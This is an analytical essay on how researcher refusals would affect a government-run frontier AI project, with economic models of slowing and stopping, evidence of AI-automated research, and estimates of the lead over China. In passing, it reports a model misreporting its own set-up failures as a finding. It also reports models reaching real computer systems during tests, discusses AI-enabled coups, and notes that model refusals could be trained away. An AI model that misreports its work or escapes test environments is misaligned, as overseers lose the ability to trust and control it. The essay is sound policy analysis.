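All 11 of Musk's co-founders have since left, according to press reports. Three had gone by August 2025, and the other eight left in the first three months of 2026, around the time Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. Musk wrote that March that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. In November 2026 the three highest-ranked models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But rivals had overtaken xAI before most of the founders left, so the departures may have been a result of its troubles as much as a cause.

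DeepSeek is better evidence that a new team can do without veterans. Most of its researchers trained in China, and hardly any are known to have worked at an American frontier company. The team relied heavily on public knowledge at first. Its first general-purpose model largely follows the design of Meta's Llama, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper on the model. By V3, the team had developed important methods of its own for saving memory and computing power. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be another form of borrowing. DeepSeek has denied doing so deliberately, though it accepts that web pages in its training data may contain text written by OpenAI's models.

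DeepSeek, however, started with help from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had owned about 10,000 AI chips for some time and employed engineers who knew how to run them. The V3 report puts the final training run at about two months on 2,048 chips, or $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure excludes earlier experiments. A group of capable engineers with a working cluster took 17 months to get close to the frontier, less than half the three or four years Luan gave for an individual to reach the top of the field.

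Meta's lab was the fastest of the four, but it also started with the most, since the company already had chips, data, training software and hundreds of people who had worked on Llama. In June 2025 it hired star researchers from its rivals and paid $14.3 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to run the lab. The lab's model, Muse Spark, ranked behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic when it came out, but far ahead of Llama 4, which had disappointed a year earlier.

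Meta is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It built Llama 4 with plenty of chips and skilled staff but without the new leaders, and its later improvement suggests that those leaders mattered a great deal. But Meta also had more computing power by 2026, and everyone had learned more about training models to reason, so the improvement can't be credited to the leaders alone.

Amazon had the same kinds of resources and got less from them. It formed a central AGI team in 2023, hired Luan and much of his startup Adept in June 2024, and two months later brought in Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who had once worked at OpenAI. Its Nova models, first released that December, were cheap to run but did not compete for first place. Keenable's *Amazon AGI has narrowed to one bet* (2026), an automated scan of press reports up to September 4, reports that Amazon had cut back most of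 the Nova line and closed Luan's former San Francisco lab. Amazon was putting its engineers and chips into a single flagship model under Abbeel, reportedly planned for release around its re:Invent conference at the end of 2026.

Amazon had less need than xAI to build the best model itself, because it had invested many billions of dollars in Anthropic and could sell Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. That may explain some of Amazon's difficulties, but they still suggest that a large budget and a few well-known researchers are not enough for a national project.

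### What a government could copy

Computing power is the easiest of these advantages for a government to match, since it could take over existing data centres. It could also use published methods and open models, which are available to anyone. In 2022 EleutherAI, a volunteer group with donated computing time, used published methods to train a working language model with 20 billion parameters. The model was still far behind the frontier, as GPT-3, released 20 months earlier, had 175 billion.

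xAI and Meta succeeded with experienced hires, an advantage that refusals would take away from a national project. Their successes show that veterans can rebuild quickly somewhere else, which would hurt a project that had lost them. They don't show that a project could do without veterans. A government that controlled every American frontier company would also have no domestic rival to hire from.

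A project could recruit some of the researchers it lacks from the growing number of startups founded by former leaders of frontier companies. FutureSearch, in an automated forecast of these startups' hiring, lists Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, and Ineffable Intelligence, whose chief executive is the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. It expects non-compete periods of six to 12 months to slow the startups' recruitment. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, but other places do, including Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters. A government that owned the former employer could waive them. It would have more trouble recruiting people who had left a large company because they wanted independence.

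The startups also suggest that a project might need few veterans. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI, which has about 320 employees, but FutureSearch could identify only a few of them as senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A similar structure could suit a national project in which most leaders refused but a couple of dozen stayed. It will remain unproven at the frontier until one of these companies releases a leading model.

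DeepSeek's 17 months are the best available guess at how long a project with good engineers and no veterans would take. A real project would have two advantages over DeepSeek, the companies' records and some remaining staff. But its task would be harder if the government wanted to stay ahead of everyone else, because it would have nobody to follow. DeepSeek was doing what others had already shown was possible, and in its own tests V3 was roughly level with a model that OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

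### AI systems as researchers in late 2026

Using AI to do the research would avoid several of these problems. AI systems don't resign over military contracts, and the citizenship rule that excludes many foreign researchers from classified work wouldn't apply to them. A government that took over a frontier company would also get its unreleased models, which are usually better than the ones on sale. A separate project would depend on companies that might restrict how it used their models.

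Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work has changed. Until 2023, employees wrote code much as they would at any technology company. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they gave whole files to coding agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. The company's agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The remaining stage is "closing the loop", in which agents build and train new models themselves. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

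Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. That figure doesn't measure how much of the research Claude does. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports the company's view that its systems are not yet fully autonomous and that people still choose the research goals.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that closing the loop is the core of the company's plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This is his paraphrase, but it fits the filing's language. In the S-1 of October 26, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

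The company's safety policy sets two conditions for that threshold. Overall progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research rather than faster growth in computing power. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed the threshold.

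The evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Cotra works there but did not take part in the study. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

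The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and the factor was 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep it from competitors. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

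Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had begun to automate parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code in October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

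Taken literally, the 88% means that a DeepMind with no staff could make only about one in eight of its usual changes. It doesn't measure how many people the remaining changes require. If a typical change takes an engineer an afternoon, the company needs nearly all its staff. If a typical change takes only five minutes of checking, a small fraction of the staff could keep up, and a government could fill most of the vacancies left by refusals with ordinary software engineers.

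The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements can be right. Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant any help that AI gives to people building the next model, and such help can be important even if overall progress stays on its old trend, for example because new ideas have become harder to find. An executive explaining a run of fast releases also has more reason to sound impressed than someone writing a risk report.

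OpenAI's researchers are evidently using more AI as well. A company chart reproduced by Willison shows that the median researcher used about $50 of coding agents a day in April 2026, $150 in June and $600 by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, which is small compared with the researchers' pay. That may be very little to spend if an agent can do even a modest part of a leading researcher's job.

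### Where the systems still fall short

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its own employees, who analyse the AI industry. Unlike the tasks in most benchmarks, these came from the normal working week and included planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch graded the results against a list of what it would expect from a person, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% in October.

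The models did well at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the attempts produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. On a large training run, a similar mistake could waste weeks of computing time.

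In the next round, in November after new releases, none of six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in a system that has to choose one of several proposals for a training run.

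Epoch's work only loosely resembles training a frontier model, and its staff chose the tasks and set the standard. Still, the pattern matches the division of labour inside the companies. AI is best at the jobs a project could most easily fill by hiring, and worst at the decisions made by the few people who are hardest to replace.

That could change within months. Epoch has already removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A government might therefore have to try replacing a researcher with its models to find out that it could.

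AI systems might also recover some of the tacit know-how that people take with them when they leave. A model could quickly read years of code, experiment logs and internal messages, and perhaps work out the reasons behind old decisions. No company has published a test of this. It would work only for decisions that left a written trace, and colleagues may have shared many of the most useful lessons in conversation.

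### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labour

If METR's estimate is right, AI must be adding far more research labour than a doubling suggests. Cotra explains why in three steps.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on better methods, which let a company get more from the same chips. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double total progress from two units to four without computing power growing any faster, better methods would have to contribute three units, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

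Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

The third step is that discoveries get harder to make as a company uses up the easy ones. A faster pace uses them up sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to roughly ten times, though she calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that the company's internal models made them about 12 times as productive. This gives Cotra's figure some support, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. If Anthropic's progress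 had really accelerated by a factor of 1.4 rather than two, the labour needed would be much smaller.

Even if AI increased a project's research labour tenfold, the effect of a refusal would depend on whether AI multiplied each person's work or did research on its own. Suppose 100 researchers and their AI systems do as much as 1,000 researchers could without AI, and then 30 of the researchers refuse to work. If AI multiplies each person's work by ten, the other 70 do the work of 700, and the project loses 30% of its research labour, the same share it would lose without AI. If the AI systems instead do the work of 900 on their own and the people add 100, the project loses only 3%.

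Cotra's own description is closer to multiplication, with each researcher experiencing ten days of work for every day that passes outside. The evidence from DeepMind is also closer to multiplication, because people there still have a hand in most changes. As agents take on longer tasks without supervision, their work should increasingly add to the researchers' work rather than multiply it. Refusals would then matter less every year, even if the same number of people refused.

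### When staff lose the power to refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops the political side of this argument. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running, and if enough of them refused, the attempt failed. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that check, because a small group at the top could act without anyone else's consent.

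The same logic applies to the researchers in a national project, whether or not anyone in it is planning a coup. Their refusals matter only while the project needs their labour. Once AI systems can do the research and follow the instructions of whoever runs the project, the work continues even if employees resign in protest. Employees who stay would also have less influence, because a director who no longer needs them has less reason to listen to their concerns. Fewer people would be in a position to notice and report wrongdoing.

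Refusals would therefore do the most harm to a project before automation is complete, while it still needs people to build the systems that will replace them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. On that forecast, researchers who would object to a national project may have only about two years in which refusing could do it much harm. This would give a government that expected strong opposition a reason to wait, and researchers who foresaw that a reason to make their demands early.

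AI systems that replaced researchers might not always obey. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable models. A government that controlled the weights could try to train those refusals away. It would need people who could do that without damaging the model, and some of them might be among the researchers who had refused to work on the project. But many more people can remove a model's refusals than can build a frontier model, so this would be a weak barrier.

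### When judgement becomes scarcer

The opposing view is that automation could make the remaining people more important. A researcher might spend one hour deciding on an experiment and nine hours running it. If AI ran the experiments, the same person could direct ten in the time that one used to take, and the project would lose all ten if that person refused.

Whether the loss is permanent depends on how many experiments the project has the chips to run. Ten such researchers used to run ten experiments in ten hours, and with AI they could direct a hundred. If the project has enough chips for a hundred, it needs all ten people. With chips for only ten, one researcher could direct every experiment, and the other nine could refuse without slowing the project, provided the one who stayed chose experiments as well as they did. Computing power already limits how much frontier companies can test,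 so a project could need far fewer people, though each one's judgement would matter more.

The founders and backers of Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's new startup, are betting that a handful of exceptional people with AI can do what once took hundreds. The company plans to use an automated research system to improve its own AI designs first, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). FutureSearch found only one job advertisement from the company, for a "small, in-person team". OpenAI is also working on recursive self-improvement, and recruited Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead that work.

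Automation also creates a need for supervision. Axios mentions several cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic warns in its essay that securing and monitoring AI becomes more important as it helps build its successors. A project that replaced its researchers with thousands of agents would need people who could recognise subtle mistakes or deliberate deception in work they had not done themselves. Many of the people best qualified to do this are safety researchers, who may also be among the most likely to refuse if they thought the project reckless.

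According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic describes three possible futures and thinks the most likely is one in which AI keeps speeding up software work but people stay in control of research on new models. That is in tension with Clark's forecast, and the difference matters more to a national project than any current measurement. A few dozen well-placed refusals could still hurt the project in 2029 if people keep control because only they can make the main decisions. But if they keep control only because the company prefers it, a government in a hurry could let AI run the research instead.

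## Would a few hundred refusals stop a national project or slow it?

A few hundred refusals would probably delay a two-year national project by a few months to a year and a half. They could halt it for a while if everyone who could do some essential job refused. Two simple models, one of slowing and one of stopping, help show what the outcome depends on. Neither is a forecast, because nobody has measured most of their inputs.

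### How much slower research would be

The slowing model treats research as the joint product of computing power and people:

research speed = [a·C^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r)

C is the computing power available for research. L is effective research labour, which weights each staff member by how much they contribute. Both are 1 before anyone refuses, so the speed is also 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power matters relative to labour.

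The number r determines how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is above 1, computing power and researchers are substitutes, and a project short of researchers can compensate by running more experiments. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of either one limits the whole project. At exactly 1, r is zero and the formula becomes C^a × L^(1 − a).

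Suppose a = 0.5, the project keeps all its computing power, and 300 of its 1,000 researchers refuse, or 30%, the top of the plausible range for a peacetime takeover on good terms. If the 300 are average researchers, L falls to 0.7. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and the speed is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/0.7), or 0.82. If the 300 had been doing 60% of the work, which means each contributed 3.5 times as much as the average colleague who stayed, L falls to 0.4.

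| Elasticity | Speed if the 300 are average | Length of a two-year project | Speed if the 300 did 60% of the work | Length of a two-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.4 years | 0.57 | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 0.84 | 2.4 years | 0.63 | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2.4 years | 0.67 | 3.0 years |

The delay is about five months if average researchers refuse and 12 to 18 months if the most productive ones do. Who refuses matters much more here than the elasticity. For a small loss, the speed falls by about (1 − a) times the share of labour lost, whatever the elasticity. The elasticity matters only when the loss is very large. If refusals removed 90% of the effective labour, a two-year project would take 11 years at an elasticity of 0.5 and under five years at an elasticity of 2.

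At a 10% refusal rate, which is more plausible than 30%, losing 100 average researchers would delay the project by only about six weeks.

The weight of 0.5 probably overstates researchers' importance somewhat. If a company spends its money sensibly, each input's share of the cost is a rough guide to its weight. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Pay for research staff, including stock, made up 29% to 49% of that cost. With a labour weight of 0.3, the two-year project would take 2.2 to 2.9 years instead of 2.4 to 3.5.

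Spending on chips has since grown enormously. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Even if each of its 5,300 employees cost $1 million a year, staff would account for about 12% of combined spending on staff and computing. Staff would take a larger share in a research project, because much of Anthropic's computing power serves customers. Pay can also understate what researchers contribute, because they make their colleagues more productive, as the studies of scientists' deaths found.

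Two other simplifications make the delays in the table look too long. First, large training runs take the same time on the same chips however many people have left. If those runs take up six of the project's 24 months, only the other 18 months stretch, and the worst case falls from 3.5 years to 3.1. Second, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes" effect. Losing people therefore removes some duplicated work too. If progress rises only with the square root of research effort, the worst case falls from 3.5 years to 2.6. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the confusion of the first months, when the remaining staff would have to take over unfinished work from people who had left.

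### Can computing power make up for missing researchers?

The best-known study of the elasticity at frontier companies gives two contradictory estimates. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly records of staff, wages and computing power from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It examines how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers. If the relative price of computing halves and a company buys exactly twice as much per researcher, the elasticity is 1. Buying more than twice as much points to a higher elasticity.

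When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power directly, they got an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, researchers and chips would be good substitutes, and if the price of computing power halved relative to wages, a company would give each researcher about six times as much of it.

They then measured computing power by how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of the latest models. Frontier models keep growing, so a company with ten times as many chips can't run any more of these experiments if its models also take ten times as much computing power to train. This measure gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, research would need its inputs in fixed proportions, and more of one would be useless without more of the other.

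The two results differ because they use different prices for computing. Over the decade, the companies' research spending shifted from wages towards computing. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so the shift is what we would expect if computing can replace researchers. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it. Which result is right therefore depends on whether researchers need large experiments or can learn what they need from small ones.

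The elasticity makes a large difference to a national project only if the most productive researchers refuse. At an elasticity of 2.58, the two-year project takes 2.4 years after average refusals and 3.0 years if the people who refuse did 60% of the work. At an elasticity of zero, the scarcer input sets the speed, so the project takes 2.9 years in the first case and 5.0 in the second. That three-year delay would be close to crippling even without a rival.

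Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one-third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They warn that the near-zero result could be badly wrong because this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant. They also treat all researchers as equally skilled, so their estimates can't show whether losing the most skilled ones would do more damage, which is the question that matters most here. The companies in their data had years to adjust. A project that lost 300 people in a week could not redesign its work immediately, so the elasticity is probably lower in the first months than over several years.

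A high elasticity would help a government that had taken over several companies, because it could pool their chips. Suppose C doubles while L falls to 0.4. The speed is then 0.67 at an elasticity of 0.5, 0.89 at 1 and 1.05 at 2. The extra chips could fully replace the missing people at an elasticity of 2, but at 0.5 they would recover less than a quarter of the lost speed.

Economists mostly study this elasticity because they are interested in the opposite shortage, in which AI supplies plenty of research labour but there are too few chips to test its ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments as one possible bottleneck, and human labour as another if AI can do only some parts of research. A low elasticity makes refusals slow a project more when labour is scarce, but abundant AI labour would reverse this. Suppose AI multiplies each researcher's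 work by ten, so that refusals by 300 average researchers reduce L from 10 to 7. The speed falls by about 23% at an elasticity of 2 but by less than 4% at 0.5, because the shortage of chips was already holding the project back.

### When a missing role stops the work

So far we have assumed that enough work by others can make up for the loss of any researcher. But real projects also have essential jobs that other kinds of work can't replace. If nobody can keep thousands of chips working in step, hiring more data specialists won't get the model trained.

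Economists have a standard way to describe such work. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his theory after the part that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather had made its O-rings, a type of seal, malfunction. Kremer's model has a product that requires n tasks. Each worker has a skill q, the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving out capital and the size of the firm, the expected output is proportional to

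q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In Kremer's theory, a worker's skill, q, is the average share of a product's value that survives their task. These shares multiply across tasks, so small differences in skill can greatly reduce output. If 20 tasks are each done by someone with a q of 0.99, the product keeps 82% of its value on average. If six of the 20 people refuse and their replacements have a q of 0.90, it keeps only 46%, so the project loses almost half its expected output. In the theory, a firm can't fix this by assigning two mediocre people to the job of one good one.

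Kremer adds that this matters more where the equipment is expensive, because skilled workers are less likely to make mistakes that waste the cost of using it. A frontier training run is an extreme case. In a variant of the theory where work passes through several stages and workers can catch defects along the way, the best people belong at the end, where a mistake ruins the most work. For a national project, that suggests keeping its few veterans for the final decisions on a large run and letting newcomers make their mistakes in small trials.

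An empty role is the limiting case, with a q of zero. How likely one is depends on redundancy. Suppose a project has 20 essential roles with h holders each, and each holder refuses with probability p, independently of the others. A particular role is empty if all its holders refuse, which has a probability of p^h. The chance that at least one of the 20 is empty is

1 − (1 − p^h)^20

With two holders per role and a 30% refusal rate, each role has a 9% chance of being empty. The chance that all 20 roles are filled is 0.91^20, or 15%, so the chance that at least one is empty is 85%.

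| Holders per role | 2% refuse | 10% refuse | 30% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 18% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 2% | 42% |
| 5 | practically 0% | 0.02% | 5% |

Training three more people for each role, only 60 in total, would reduce the risk from 85% to 5%, even though 30% of the holders would still refuse. A government or company that wanted to protect itself could do this before any takeover.

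Nobody has published a list of essential roles, so 20 roles is only an illustration. With 40 roles and five holders each, the risk of a gap at a 30% refusal rate would be 9% instead of 5%. The number of holders per role is a bigger uncertainty. If a frontier company has 30 to 130 essential people and 20 roles, it has between 1.5 and 6.5 people per role, and the risk of a gap could be anywhere from almost certain to negligible.

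Merging companies would make a gap much less likely. If five companies each had two holders per role, the merged project would have ten, and the chance of a gap at a 30% refusal rate would fall from 85% to about 0.01%. The real chance would be higher, because an engineer from one company could not run another's software on the first day. Even so, a project that merged several companies would be much harder to stop than one that took over a single company.

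If a government classified the essential roles, the citizenship rule for classified work would raise the risk of a gap again. If only half the holders can get a clearance and 30% of those refuse, each person has a 65% chance of being unavailable. With five holders per role, the chance of a gap rises from 5% to 92%. With ten, it is 24%.

### Refusals that happen together

The table assumes that people decide independently, as Kremer assumes for mistakes. Colleagues who do the same job probably talk to each other, trust the same manager and have similar views of the government. Even a slight tendency to decide together makes gaps much more likely. Suppose each role has five holders and a 10% chance that they decide as a group, with the group refusing 30% of the time. Otherwise they decide separately, as before. The overall refusal rate is still 30%, but the chance that a given role is empty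 rises from 0.2% to 3.2%, and the chance of at least one gap rises from 5% to 48%.

Coordination across the whole staff can raise or lower the chance of a gap, depending on how many people can fill each role. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the companies' leaders call on everyone to refuse. If they do, 90% refuse; otherwise, 10% do. The average is again 30%. With five holders per role, the chance of a gap is about 25%, five times as high as with independent decisions. With two holders, the chance is 39%, compared with 85% for independent decisions, because most refusals now happen in the same crisis and few people refuse the rest of the time. In a crisis, about 16 of the 20 two-holder roles are empty, and the project has lost nearly its whole team.

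A deliberate campaign would need far fewer people than in either of these examples. In a project with 100 holders, the five people who shared one role could leave it unfilled by refusing together, while 30 people chosen at random would probably leave every role with someone in it. The campaign would also be fragile, because once four of the five had gone, the government would have to persuade only the last one to stay, and could offer that person almost any salary. The project might then continue with one person in that role, who could threaten to leave at any time.

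### Which model fits a frontier project

Each model fits different jobs. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* extends Kremer's theory by dividing an economy into two kinds of work. In "O-ring" jobs, the value of a worker's skill depends strongly on everyone else's. In "foolproof" jobs, two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent worker. Gathering data, writing tests and most ordinary programming are close to foolproof, so the slowing model is a reasonable guide for them. Deciding what goes into a pretraining run is much closer to an O-ring job.

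The stopping model overstates the damage from refusals because it treats each role as either filled or empty. A capable engineer who has watched a colleague balance data mixtures can usually do the job badly, which is much better than leaving it undone. The formula for research speed gives a sense of how much better if its inputs are the 20 roles, equally important and with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. With one role at half strength, the project runs at 95% of its normal speed. With that role at a tenth of its strength, the speed is 69%, and at a hundredth it is 17%. At zero the project stops. The damage is severe only when a role is nearly empty, so even a poor substitute prevents most of it.

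Past departures are also evidence that refusals would not often stop a project. OpenAI and Google have lost leading researchers without their work visibly halting, which suggests that not many roles there had only one holder. This is weaker evidence about a mass refusal, because the people who could replace those who refuse might refuse too.

The length of a gap matters as much as its likelihood. DeepSeek took 17 months from its founding to build a whole team and produce a model near the frontier, so 17 months is a rough upper limit for filling a single role. A good engineer with experienced colleagues in neighbouring roles might need much less, so even a complete stop would probably delay the project by a year or so. In the worst plausible case, losing the most productive people slows the work, and one role also stays empty for 17 months while nothing else can proceed. A two-year project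 would then take nearly five years. That would cripple it by most standards, but several unlikely things would have to happen together.

Taking over a company's chips would keep C at its old level or higher. That would limit the slowdown but wouldn't fill an empty role, and a cluster is useless without people who can run it. Taking over the company's code and records would help with both problems, because they raise L and let people in neighbouring jobs fill a gap sooner. If good records let one more colleague take over each role, a project with two holders per role would in effect have three, and its risk of a gap at a 30% refusal rate would fall from 85% to 42%.

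A separate government laboratory, set up without taking over the companies, would have none of these advantages. It would have to recruit people from the companies, and each refusal would leave a position unfilled. A few hundred refusals could do much more harm to it than to a project that had seized the companies, although the country would still have the companies, which would go on building models.

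### A rival only months behind

A five-month delay is longer than one current estimate of the American lead over China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best ones available to the public in any form. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

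China is further behind on other measures. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The lag also varies by skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking and other computer security tasks, where the best downloadable model was also Chinese.

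Three to eight months is a fair summary of the lead in late 2026. That covers only released models, and the leading companies on both sides may have better private ones. Any single number also goes out of date almost immediately. The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Twenty-nine days later it was 93, because there had been no better Chinese release that Raschka could count.

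The slowing model gives an estimate of how long such a lead would last. Suppose the United States is g months ahead and China keeps making one month of progress each month. An American project working at speed s loses (1 − s) months of its lead every month, so the lead is gone after g/(1 − s) months.

| Lead at the start | Speed 0.82 (average researchers refuse) | Speed 0.57 (the most productive refuse) |
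|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 45 months | 19 months |

At a speed of 0.82, the two-year project would take about 29 months. An eight-month lead would shrink to about three months by then, and a three-month lead would disappear a year before the end. If the most productive researchers refused, the project would take three and a half years and lose the lead in either case. The same 300 refusals could therefore leave the country ahead or behind, depending on the size of its initial lead, which the best available measures put at between three and eight months.

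China's progress might slow as it neared the frontier, because its companies would have fewer advances to follow, especially if the American project kept its methods secret. But Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. If a few researchers left the American project for a Chinese company, they would hurt the project both by leaving and by helping its rival.

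People also disagree about whether losing the lead for a few months would matter. One argument that it would is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's claim that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They also show that this is least likely if computing power and research labour are strong complements, because a leader with better AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments, and a rival with enough chips would have time to catch up. On that view, a delay of several months would hurt a national project, but the project could recover.

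How much a delay would matter also depends on what the government wanted from the project. If it took over the companies to stay ahead of China, a year's delay could defeat the purpose. If its main aim was to stop theft or to keep dangerous models under control, it might accept the same delay, and some officials might even welcome it.
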